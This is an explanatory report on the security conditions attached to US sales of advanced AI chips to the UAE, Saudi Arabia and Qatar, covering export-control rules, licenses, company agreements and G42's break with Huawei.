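# Security Conditions in US AI Chip and Data-Center Deals with the Gulf States

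## The deals, the companies and the export rules behind them

In 2025 the United States began to approve large sales of its advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and in November 2026 it agreed to allow them to Qatar. American companies need the US government's permission to ship these chips to most Gulf buyers, and Washington has used that requirement to get buyers to accept security conditions and promise to invest in the United States. Until July 2026, the security conditions on Emirati purchases came mainly from export licenses. A new rule then let G42, the UAE's main AI company, and a short list of other recipients take delivery in the UAE without a license. Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain under the older system.

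### The chips

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications at the same time, which is most of the work in training or running a neural network. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sells them in generations: Hopper (the H100 and H200), then Blackwell (the B200 and GB300), then Rubin. US regulations pick out the advanced ones mainly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

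TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Chips that score 4,800 or more fall under the strictest control. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design, can do 156 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992, just above the threshold. The H100 scores about 15,800, and the Blackwell chips in the Gulf deals score higher still.

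A large AI model uses thousands of chips that work on parts of the same calculation and continually exchange results, so the wiring between them matters nearly as much as the chips. Nvidia therefore sells the GB300 mostly in racks, which are cabinets where 72 processors share power, cooling and fast connections. A cluster is many racks on one network.

The industry measures such clusters by the electricity they draw. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), 35,000 Blackwell processors are enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center. That is a little under 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At the same ratio, a 1-gigawatt site would hold about 350,000 chips and a 5-gigawatt site about 1.75 million.

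The US government controls these exports because of China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, military and civilian. The controls began with a rule of October 7, 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and weaker chips to China, replacing a flat refusal. The change did not cover Blackwell and Rubin chips, which are the ones the Gulf wants.

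### How the export rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

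Every controlled item has a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090.

US export rules sort countries into groups, and one country can belong to several. Group A:5 holds Washington's closest export-control partners. Group D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4, so they came under the chip license requirement when BIS extended it to several D groups in October 2023.

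In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, which would ordinarily have ended the license requirement. But BIS kept the requirement for AI chips and exempted only deliveries in which the final recipient and every end user appear on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* that an Emirati state-owned corporation that is not on the list still needs a license.

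In the export rules, an end user is the party that receives and uses the exported item. If a cloud company installs a rack in Abu Dhabi and rents time on it to a bank, the cloud company is the end user and the bank is its customer. A sale to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country requires a license wherever the buyer's office is, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the requirement by opening a subsidiary in Dubai.

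A license is BIS's permission for a particular export, and BIS can attach legally binding conditions to it. The EAR still apply after delivery, covering reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, such as between two companies in Abu Dhabi. They also cover chips that were never in the United States. A factory in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's processors using American technology, which is enough to bring the chips under US jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule.

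These rules long had a gap for rented chips. A customer who uses a chip over a network receives no goods, and BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, compares that advice with the interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, which largely reverses it for AI chips. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the export restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's current term for AI.) An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 H100s) of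 remote computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The new control also applies to the UAE's favored companies, because BIS placed it in part 744 of the EAR and had stated in July that being on the Supplement No. 8 list does not override part 744. The control's legal basis is less certain. According to WilmerHale, BIS appears to be claiming broader power than before, and it had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently believing it needed one.

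### The companies

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is the Abu Dhabi company at the center of the Emirati deals. Core42 is its cloud division. Its investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Reuters, in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), describes G42 as under his control. If the company committed a breach, he would have to answer to Washington for it while helping to run the government that Washington would ask to investigate. American suspicion of G42 stems partly from its past ties to China, particularly to the equipment maker Huawei.

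EnterpriseAM reports that Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi vehicle, paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. Just Security attributes the purchase to the UAE's national security adviser and notes that the chip approvals of November 2025 came after it. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the money influenced the approvals, though the order of events does not prove a bargain.

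MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It is not on the Supplement No. 8 list, but BIS wrote in the July rule that it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX.

Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain once announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years, but the approval it received in November 2025 was for 35,000. Qatar's national company is QAI.

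Nvidia sells the chips, and other US companies build, run or rent the data centers. Eight of those companies have license-free status in the UAE: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Several are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers around the world.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt group of data centers in Abu Dhabi. The US and UAE presidents attended its unveiling on May 15, 2025. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) sets out the original design, in which G42 would build the 10-square-mile campus and American companies would help operate it. US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers would use the computing power and could serve customers within 3,200 kilometers, an area with nearly half of the world's population.

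Stargate UAE is the first part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. People often use the name for the whole campus, which confuses the cost figures. In *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026), Cabral quotes the Emirati AI minister as giving "more than $30 billion" for the 5-gigawatt development, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. It is more likely that $30 billion covers only the first gigawatt, because 350,000 Blackwell chips alone would cost most of that amount or more.

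Construction of Stargate UAE has continued since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Earlier that month, the buildings for the first 200 megawatts were already standing and the mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to the contractor's statement in Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

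In September, Reuters still reported that the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. But four of its sources expected the rest of the campus to become a network of sites across the country, with some facilities underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would make the chips harder to bomb, but also harder to inspect, because they would be spread across several fenced compounds instead of one.

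### Chronology

- October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips. A year later it extends the license requirement to the Gulf.
- April 2024: Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42.
- May 2025: The Trump administration drops the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that President Biden's government had issued in January. Days later the two governments announce the campus and a short statement of joint aims, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. Saudi Arabia launches Humain the same week.
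- September and October 2025: The Commerce Department grants the first licenses since the framework, for American companies' data centers in the UAE, Microsoft's among them.
- November 2025: It approves the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain.
- December 2025: Humain receives at least some Blackwell chips.
- May 2026: The first chips reach G42.
- July 10, 2026: The UAE rule takes effect, and G42, Core42 and the other listed recipients no longer need licenses.
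- November 19, 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect.
- November 23, 2026: The Commerce Department agrees to authorize up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028, of which 200,000 are for American-operated data centers and 100,000 for QAI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).
- April 6, 2027: The license-free status of G42 and Core42 expires unless BIS decides otherwise.

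### What Washington fears, and what it asks for

Before 2025 the United States blocked large sales of AI chips to the Gulf for fear that they would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). This risk is called diversion, the physical movement of chips to an unauthorized recipient. The UAE is a major shipping hub, and BIS keeps an export control officer there partly to stop smuggling networks from exploiting it. Congress is now most worried about a case involving a different company, Megaspeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly sent on to China.

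A Chinese company can use chips in the Gulf without smuggling them by renting time in a data center there, directly or through a front company, and training its model remotely. An inspector would find every chip in place, and only customer records or the pattern of use could reveal the tenant. When the July rule came out, Just Security objected that it removed the existing limits on such access in the UAE, because those limits were terms of licenses that listed companies no longer needed. The objection was sound at the time, but the November rule restores a limit, although it is not triggered by a Chinese customer below the 12-million threshold.

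The remaining fear is that someone will steal the chip technology or the AI models that run on it. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The owner may never notice, because copying leaves the original weights in place.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the campus in 2025 as a way to extend American technology to a strategic partner, and supporters of the deals often add that the Gulf states would buy from Huawei if they couldn't buy from Nvidia. Just Security replies that by July 2026 Washington had given up control over a valuable resource and received no visible new security commitments in return. Much of this disagreement depends on how well the security conditions work.

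There are four kinds of conditions. Chinese equipment must stay out of the data centers. American companies are to operate much of the capacity. Operators must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Gulf investors must make matching investments in the United States.

The ban on Chinese equipment is mainly meant to prevent theft, and customer vetting to prevent remote access. American operation is supposed to help with all three dangers, because a US company has staff on the site and a great deal to lose at home. Matching investment is a price for the chips and does nothing to protect them. The Commerce Department took that price seriously and, according to Just Security, reportedly authorized sales to the UAE only after pressing the Emiratis to fulfill their investment pledges.

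Before July 2026, BIS could write the security conditions into each license for the UAE, and it still can for Saudi Arabia and Qatar. A new shipment to G42 no longer needs a license, so BIS can't impose the conditions that way.

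## Which promises are legally binding, and which are public

A company that breaks a promise about Gulf AI chips might face a US federal penalty, a lawsuit from a business partner, or only bad press, depending on the kind of document that contains the promise. The deals rely on five kinds of document.

BIS regulations in the EAR are public and bind anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips, including foreign companies. License conditions have the same legal force, but only for the parties to the license, and BIS does not normally publish them. A framework between governments records what both intend to do. If one government does not follow through, the other can complain or withhold what it promised in return. A contract binds the companies that signed it. A public statement, such as a press release or an executive's social media post, gives nobody a right to enforce it.

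| Kind of commitment | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Can the public read it? | Gulf examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Anyone who ships or transfers the chips | BIS and US prosecutors | Yes | July 2026 UAE rule; November 2026 remote-access rule |
| License condition | The parties to that license | BIS and US prosecutors | Usually not | November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain |
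| Government framework | The governments, politically | Each government, by withholding cooperation | Often only a summary | May 2025 US-UAE framework; November 2025 US-Saudi memorandum and partnership; Pax Silica |
| Contract | The companies that signed | Those companies | Usually not | Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42 |
| Public statement | Nobody | Nobody directly | Yes | BIS's promise about MGX; Core42's pledge to keep its controls |

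### Agreements between governments

The public text of the May 2025 framework between the United States and the UAE is four sentences long. The U.S. Department of Commerce refers in it to "a set of joint commitments" on protecting technology but does not list them. The Abu Dhabi data centers are to meet "robust US security standards", which the text does not name. A working group was to start within 30 days and monitor progress. The text sets no penalty for falling short and no procedure for deciding whether a party has fallen short.

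The framework still mattered legally, because BIS cited it in July 2026 as a reason for giving Emirati buyers license-free access. The regulation granting that access therefore rests partly on commitments the public has not seen.

Saudi Arabia has two documents of this kind, both from November 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* has one sentence on an AI memorandum of understanding, which is supposed to give the kingdom American systems while protecting US technology "from foreign influence". A day later, the Saudi foreign minister and the US secretary of state signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership that includes the supply of advanced chips, according to *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* from AGSI, a research institute that specializes in the Gulf. AGSI analyst Robert Mogielnicki asked whether the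 governments had privately agreed on a longer delivery schedule, or whether Washington had kept the first allotment small to preserve its leverage. Neither government has answered publicly.

The UAE and Qatar have also signed the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led statement of shared aims for securing chip and AI supply chains. Signing did not change either country's status under the EAR. Qatari buyers still need licenses, and Emirati buyers needed them until BIS changed the regulation.

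### The November 2025 approvals

The approvals for G42 and Humain have more legal force because they are export licenses. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes both 35,000-chip allotments conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. The department added that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about these requirements, which suggests that some details were still open at the announcement.

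Humain received its first chips within weeks, but G42 waited about six months. Negotiations over the conditions may explain part of that delay, although Just Security also blames infighting in Washington.

The public therefore knows the maximum number of chips and the names of the buyers, but not what either company must report, how often, or what would count as a breach. American license holders have disclosed little more. Microsoft, for example, has called the safeguards in its 2025 licenses "updated and stringent" but has not published them.

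### Microsoft's agreement with G42

When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The name is misleading because the agreement is between two private companies. Microsoft (2025) describes it as a binding framework that they drew up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft also consulted members of both parties in Congress and changed the draft in response.

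Under the agreement, both companies have to meet or exceed US standards on:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- know-your-customer checks

This list of subjects is the fullest made public for any of the Gulf arrangements, but Microsoft does not explain which standard applies to a given site, who audits it or what happens after a failed audit.

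Enforcement is also a problem. BIS is not a party to the contract, so it can act on a breach only if the same conduct violates the EAR or a license. Microsoft can act, but it is a G42 shareholder and does a lot of business with G42 in the UAE, so reporting a breach could cost it money.

Accounts differ on who signed the agreement. The National paraphrases Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, as saying that the UAE did. If so, Washington could complain to another government about a breach. But Microsoft's account is more likely to be right, because Microsoft is a party to the contract.

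### The July 2026 rule, step by step

BIS's rule for the UAE took effect on July 10, 2026, without a public comment period. It covers much more than chips, including commercial satellites and spacecraft (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS expects the rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year across all these goods. That is a small number, but BIS could have used each application to set conditions on the export.

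BIS first moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, and also took it out of D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns. For most controlled goods, this lets exporters make wider use of license exceptions, which are standing permissions in the EAR that they can use without applying. The most valuable is Strategic Trade Authorization, or STA. The parties to an STA export have to meet certification, notification and recordkeeping duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

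BIS then had to keep the move to A:5 from letting every buyer in the UAE get AI chips without a license. The law firm Covington (2026) explains that, for the most powerful chips, BIS relied on a worldwide license requirement from President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but had never removed it from the EAR. For four months, then, the requirement for unlisted Emirati buyers depended on a provision that BIS was enforcing selectively. The November 2026 rule fixed this by deleting the worldwide requirement and, according to Holland & Knight, replacing it with one that names the UAE directly and exempts deals among preapproved parties.

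The exempt parties are on the list in Supplement No. 8, and they fall into three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces. They can receive chips without a license and can also use STA. State-owned corporations and government contractors are not covered.
- G42 and Core42, which can receive chips without a license but cannot use STA.
- The eight American companies and their subsidiaries, which have both privileges. They can use STA to bring in such things as thermal cameras for their data centers.

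The permission for the armed forces has no expiry date, unlike G42's, and the rule doesn't limit how many chips they can buy.

Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, remind exporters that checking the purchaser against the list is not enough. A few cases show how this works:

- A Dubai bank that buys its own rack of Blackwell chips needs a license. If it rents time on Core42's rack instead, Core42 is the end user and no license is necessary on account of the destination.
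- G42 cannot simply hand surplus racks to an unlisted Emirati company, because the license requirement also covers transfers within the UAE.
- A new G42 subsidiary is a harder case. BIS extended the American companies' status to all their subsidiaries, but the G42 entry names only G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has an entry of its own. The safer reading is that other G42 subsidiaries have to apply.

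The list does not restrict chips to particular buildings. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42 and added a note in the Federal Register that listed companies can receive goods at any of their addresses in the UAE. The note mentions only goods under STA, which neither company can use, so it looks like a drafting slip. Even without the note, the rule would not limit G42 to the Abu Dhabi campus.

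Other companies can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to tell the applicant. The rule does not mention the Defense Department, which normally takes part in reviewing license applications. The decision is based on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and ...". An approval specifies whether the company gets chips, STA or both. BIS could demand security promises before approving any company, but the rule does not require it to do so, or to publish any promises it obtains.

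MGX got a weaker commitment than G42. BIS put its promise of favorable review for MGX in the preamble, the explanatory introduction that does not become part of the EAR. MGX's transactions still need individual review, as Morgan Lewis points out, so its chips could come with stricter written conditions than G42's.

Under the regulation itself, the license-free status of G42 and Core42 ends automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The suggestion that the two companies could avoid reapplying by becoming "U.S. companies" appears only in the preamble. Egan and colleagues wrongly give the expiry date as April 10, and Morgan Lewis, in a garbled sentence, wrongly puts it 270 days after April 6, which would be January 1, 2028. The 270 days run from the rule's effective date, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) implies, and counting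 from July 10, 2026 gives April 6.

After that date, new deliveries would need licenses again. But the rule attaches no conditions to chips that arrive earlier, so G42 has a reason to take delivery of as many as it can before April.

### What binds chips that arrive without a license

License-free chips are still subject to the EAR, including Part 744, which restricts exports according to who will use the goods and what for.

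These limits were narrow in July. Besides the control on sales to companies from D:5 countries, Covington described a license requirement that applied if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use the chips to train AI models for such a company for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The two controls probably would not have covered a Chinese retailer that rented Emirati chips to train a shopping assistant.

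The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes further, and it matters for the UAE in two ways. First, once a data center starts to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license, even for chips that are already installed. Second, exporters have to warn recipients about this limit and keep records of the data center's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight adds that if the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

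BIS also used the November rule to reinterpret an older control. It now says a license was always required when a Chinese company was a data center's main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". If BIS is right, an Emirati data center with such a user could have been in violation before November, whether or not it was on the list.

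General Prohibition 10, a further catch-all, forbids anyone to deal with a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Morgan Lewis notes that "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability of a violation. A maintenance firm could therefore break the law by repairing a rack it had good reason to think was stolen.

These rules all concern who gets the chips and who uses them. They do not require G42 to keep Huawei equipment out of its buildings, screen its technicians, guard its doors or send BIS regular reports. A license can require all of that. For new chips going to G42, site security now depends on contracts and the company's own decisions.

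The July rule does not require monthly reports for the UAE, but the November rule makes them a condition of its license exemption for American companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The November rule added those five countries to the places where AI chips need a license. Each report, filed by the exporter, must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its computing power and the quantity.

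It is less clear whether the old license conditions still apply to chips that arrived before July 10. BIS did not address the question in the July rule, and Covington, Morgan Lewis, and Egan and colleagues do not discuss it either. Just Security treats the old licenses as no longer applying. Section 750.7(i) of the EAR gives that view some support. Under this general provision, license conditions end once the same goods can be shipped without a license, though liability for earlier violations remains. But the exemption here depends on who holds the chips, and G42's is temporary. If G42's old conditions have lapsed, it is unclear whether they would come back in April 2027.

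This question affects fairly few of G42's own chips, because G42 had received only a first batch, of undisclosed size, by July. But it also applies to chips that American companies had shipped to the UAE under license.

Al Kaissi wrote on social media that the idea that the July rule would lead Core42 to relax its security "makes no sense and is inaccurate", according to The National. He promised that Core42 would keep its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), the controls it designed with advice from the US government and Microsoft.

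There is good reason to believe him for now. G42 and Core42 may soon have to ask BIS to renew their status, and their compliance record would count in the decision. Morgan Lewis expects such controls to shape what Washington demands of other companies in the region, which would also make the controls awkward to abandon. But the incentive to keep the controls would be weaker if BIS made the status permanent. BIS also cannot penalize Core42 just for dropping a control that no regulation or license requires, though Microsoft might be able to object under its contract.

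### Conditions that BIS has published

A chip export program can have public rules. In 2024 BIS opened its Validated End User program to data centers. The program gives trusted foreign recipients a standing approval. BIS published the disclosure requirements for applicants and required them to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further by setting baseline security obligations for approved data centers. These were due to begin on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS abandoned the rule eight months before that date, so the obligations were never tested in practice. In November 2026 it formally deleted both the rule and the data-center program, although the general Validated End User program remains.

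The most striking comparison is the January 2026 rule on chips for China, whose conditions BIS published in the Federal Register. Exporters must show that the sales will not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers, and that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for US use. The recipient must run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The rule also requires testing in the United States before export.

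Anyone can therefore look up what a Chinese company must do to get an H200, but not what Humain must do to get a more powerful GB300. The China conditions are fairly general, and the word "rigorous" leaves much to interpretation, but Congress, competitors and journalists can at least check a company's conduct against them.

### Should the Gulf conditions be public?

In January 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, made a mainly commercial case for publishing the security standards. He called the November 2025 requirements a "vague mandate" and wrote that chipmakers and data-center operators would invest more confidently if they could read the standards. He also wanted all partners to follow the same protocols for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries, so that other governments could see what they would have to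 do to buy American chips.

Just Security gives a political reason for publishing the conditions. It argues that opaque deals have slowed exports and led the public to associate them with suspected corruption, given the Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. Publishing the conditions would let outsiders judge whether G42 got easier terms than Humain, which they cannot do now, though it would not settle whether the investment influenced anyone.

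There are also good reasons for confidentiality. License applications contain prices, customer names and building plans, and US export law generally protects such information from disclosure. A detailed description of a data center's defenses would help a thief or, during a war with Iran, someone choosing targets. Governments also bargain more freely in private, because if Riyadh could read Abu Dhabi's terms, it would ask for the same or better.

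These reasons justify withholding site plans and customer lists. They are a much weaker case for withholding the general standards, because BIS has already published standards for data centers and for sales to China without revealing such details. BIS could publish a common set of conditions for Gulf licenses and keep the site-specific parts confidential. The companies would also have to be involved, because since July the controls at G42's sites have depended heavily on the RTE and the agreement with Microsoft.

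### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

AI chips still need a license to enter Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Both are among the roughly 40 countries where this requirement predates the November rule, a figure from Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The requirement also covers American companies that build there. Amazon, for example, needs a license to bring chips into Riyadh but not into Abu Dhabi.

When BIS extended the license requirement to the Gulf in 2023, it adopted a presumption of approval for countries outside group D:5, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). The presumption excluded companies with Chinese parents. Yet Humain did not receive its approval until November 2025, so the presumption is a poor guide to how quickly BIS will act.

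Saudi Arabia's need for licenses gives Washington repeated chances to set conditions. Humain expects to need 400,000 chips over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, and the 2025 approval covers less than a tenth of that. Humain will have to return to BIS for the rest, and BIS can review how the company handled the first batch.

Qatar's agreement of November 2026 is a promise to authorize exports, so BIS can still set security conditions when it issues the licenses.

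Saudi Arabia and Qatar would both prefer the Emirati arrangement. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to serve as a template for other partners, and Just Security doubts that Washington can keep favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel. If BIS copied the rule unchanged, Humain and QAI could also receive new chips without a license, so there would be no license to which BIS could attach security conditions.

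## Keeping Chinese equipment and influence out

The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets G42 buy AI chips without a license and has no clause on Chinese equipment. G42's known commitments on Chinese equipment all predate the rule and come from interviews, a contract with Microsoft, an unpublished understanding with BIS, and perhaps old license conditions. BIS can still write a ban on Chinese hardware into Humain's licenses.

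"No Chinese equipment" can also mean several things. It can cover:

- chips and servers inside the data center
- network equipment around it, meaning the switches and routers that connect the servers to each other and to the outside world
- shareholdings, whether a Chinese investor owns part of the Gulf company or the Gulf company owns part of a Chinese one
- Chinese equipment elsewhere in the same company or country, such as a mobile network

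The public promises are uneven:

| What stays out | G42 and the UAE | Humain and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | G42: Huawei phase-out (interview, December 2023); removal of Chinese gear (Microsoft agreement, April 2024) | Humain: no purchases from Huawei (interview, October 2025) |
| Network equipment | The same promises, for G42's own systems | The same promise, for Humain's own purchases |
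| Shareholdings | G42: divestment from China (unpublished understanding with BIS, 2023; announcement, February 2024) | None public |
| Elsewhere in the company | Microsoft agreement covers G42's operations | Humain: Huawei purchases only |
| Elsewhere in the country | None public | None public |

Some members of Congress wanted a broader exclusion. *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025), from the chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for strict limits on doing business with entities affiliated with that party. Under such limits, a research contract could count against a company even if no hardware changed hands.

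The Gulf governments are unlikely to go that far. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and The Washington Institute quotes an Emirati presidential adviser as saying in 2022 that the country had "no interest in choosing sides between great powers".

### How G42 gave up Huawei

G42 had Chinese suppliers, research partners and investments. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) reported that Huawei sold G42 servers and other data-center equipment. During the pandemic, G42 worked on virus testing with BGI, a Chinese genomics company that is on US blacklists. *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (Free Malaysia Today, 2023) reported that by March 2023 G42's investment arm, 42XFund, had bought a stake of more than $100 million in ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

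American officials also distrusted G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. He was born in China, studied in the United States and later gave up his American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. Before G42, he ran a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that helped the authorities spy on activists and journalists. He also worked with Huawei while at the subsidiary.

US officials first applied pressure in private. In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon that the Emirates had to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June American officials gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm G42's break with its Chinese partners, and he agreed to them. These details come from a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026, summarized in Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American super-technologies*.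 According to Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), G42 reached an understanding with BIS that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures.

The dispute became public in November 2023, when the New York Times reported that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure (Fortune, 2023). Within two weeks, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 had to make a choice: "We cannot work with both sides." Confino describes a pledge to phase out hardware purchases from Huawei, which G42 could keep while running any Huawei servers it already had for years.

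The April 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 required G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, according to a New York Times article that Deccan Herald republished.

Neither step satisfied Congress. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), had asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign parties that need a license to receive US goods. He wrote that G42 had active relationships with Huawei and BGI, and that Xiao was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses. He also warned that Huawei could get advanced hardware and cloud computing through G42.

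Gallagher based the claims about Xiao's network partly on documents that the committee reviewed but did not publish with the letter, so outsiders can't fully check the claims. Bloomberg (2024) reported that G42 "categorically" denied connections to the Chinese government or its military industry. BIS did not blacklist the company.

After Microsoft's deal with G42, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole US intelligence community, to examine it. In its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024), the committee acknowledged that the deal could be good for America but wanted it to wait for that assessment.

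The best evidence that G42 removed Huawei equipment comes from the CIA. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agency sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42, and he gradually became the person who told the Emiratis what Washington wanted changed. Xiao assured him that Americans could have access to G42's data centers and employees. When US intelligence contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon told G42 or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. Nasha Niva reports that G42 got rid of $150 million worth of Huawei equipment.

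This account is encouraging because someone outside G42 was checking and the company responded. But it also means some of Xiao's assurances were wrong when he gave them, and the corrections depended on American spies noticing the errors. Gannon was both judging the company and helping it pass, and he later became a private consultant to American businesses in the Emirates. Those on the National Security Council who supported cooperation with the UAE generally distrusted CIA analysts' assessments and asked Gannon for his personal opinion.

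Giving up its Huawei equipment was also fairly cheap for G42. The 35,000 Blackwell chips it won approval to buy in 2025 cost roughly $3 billion, about 20 times the value of that equipment.

TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* paraphrases Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, as telling a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had cut its China ties "to the best of his knowledge" after thorough due diligence. Five months later BIS gave G42 its license-free status.

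### Where the Chinese shares went

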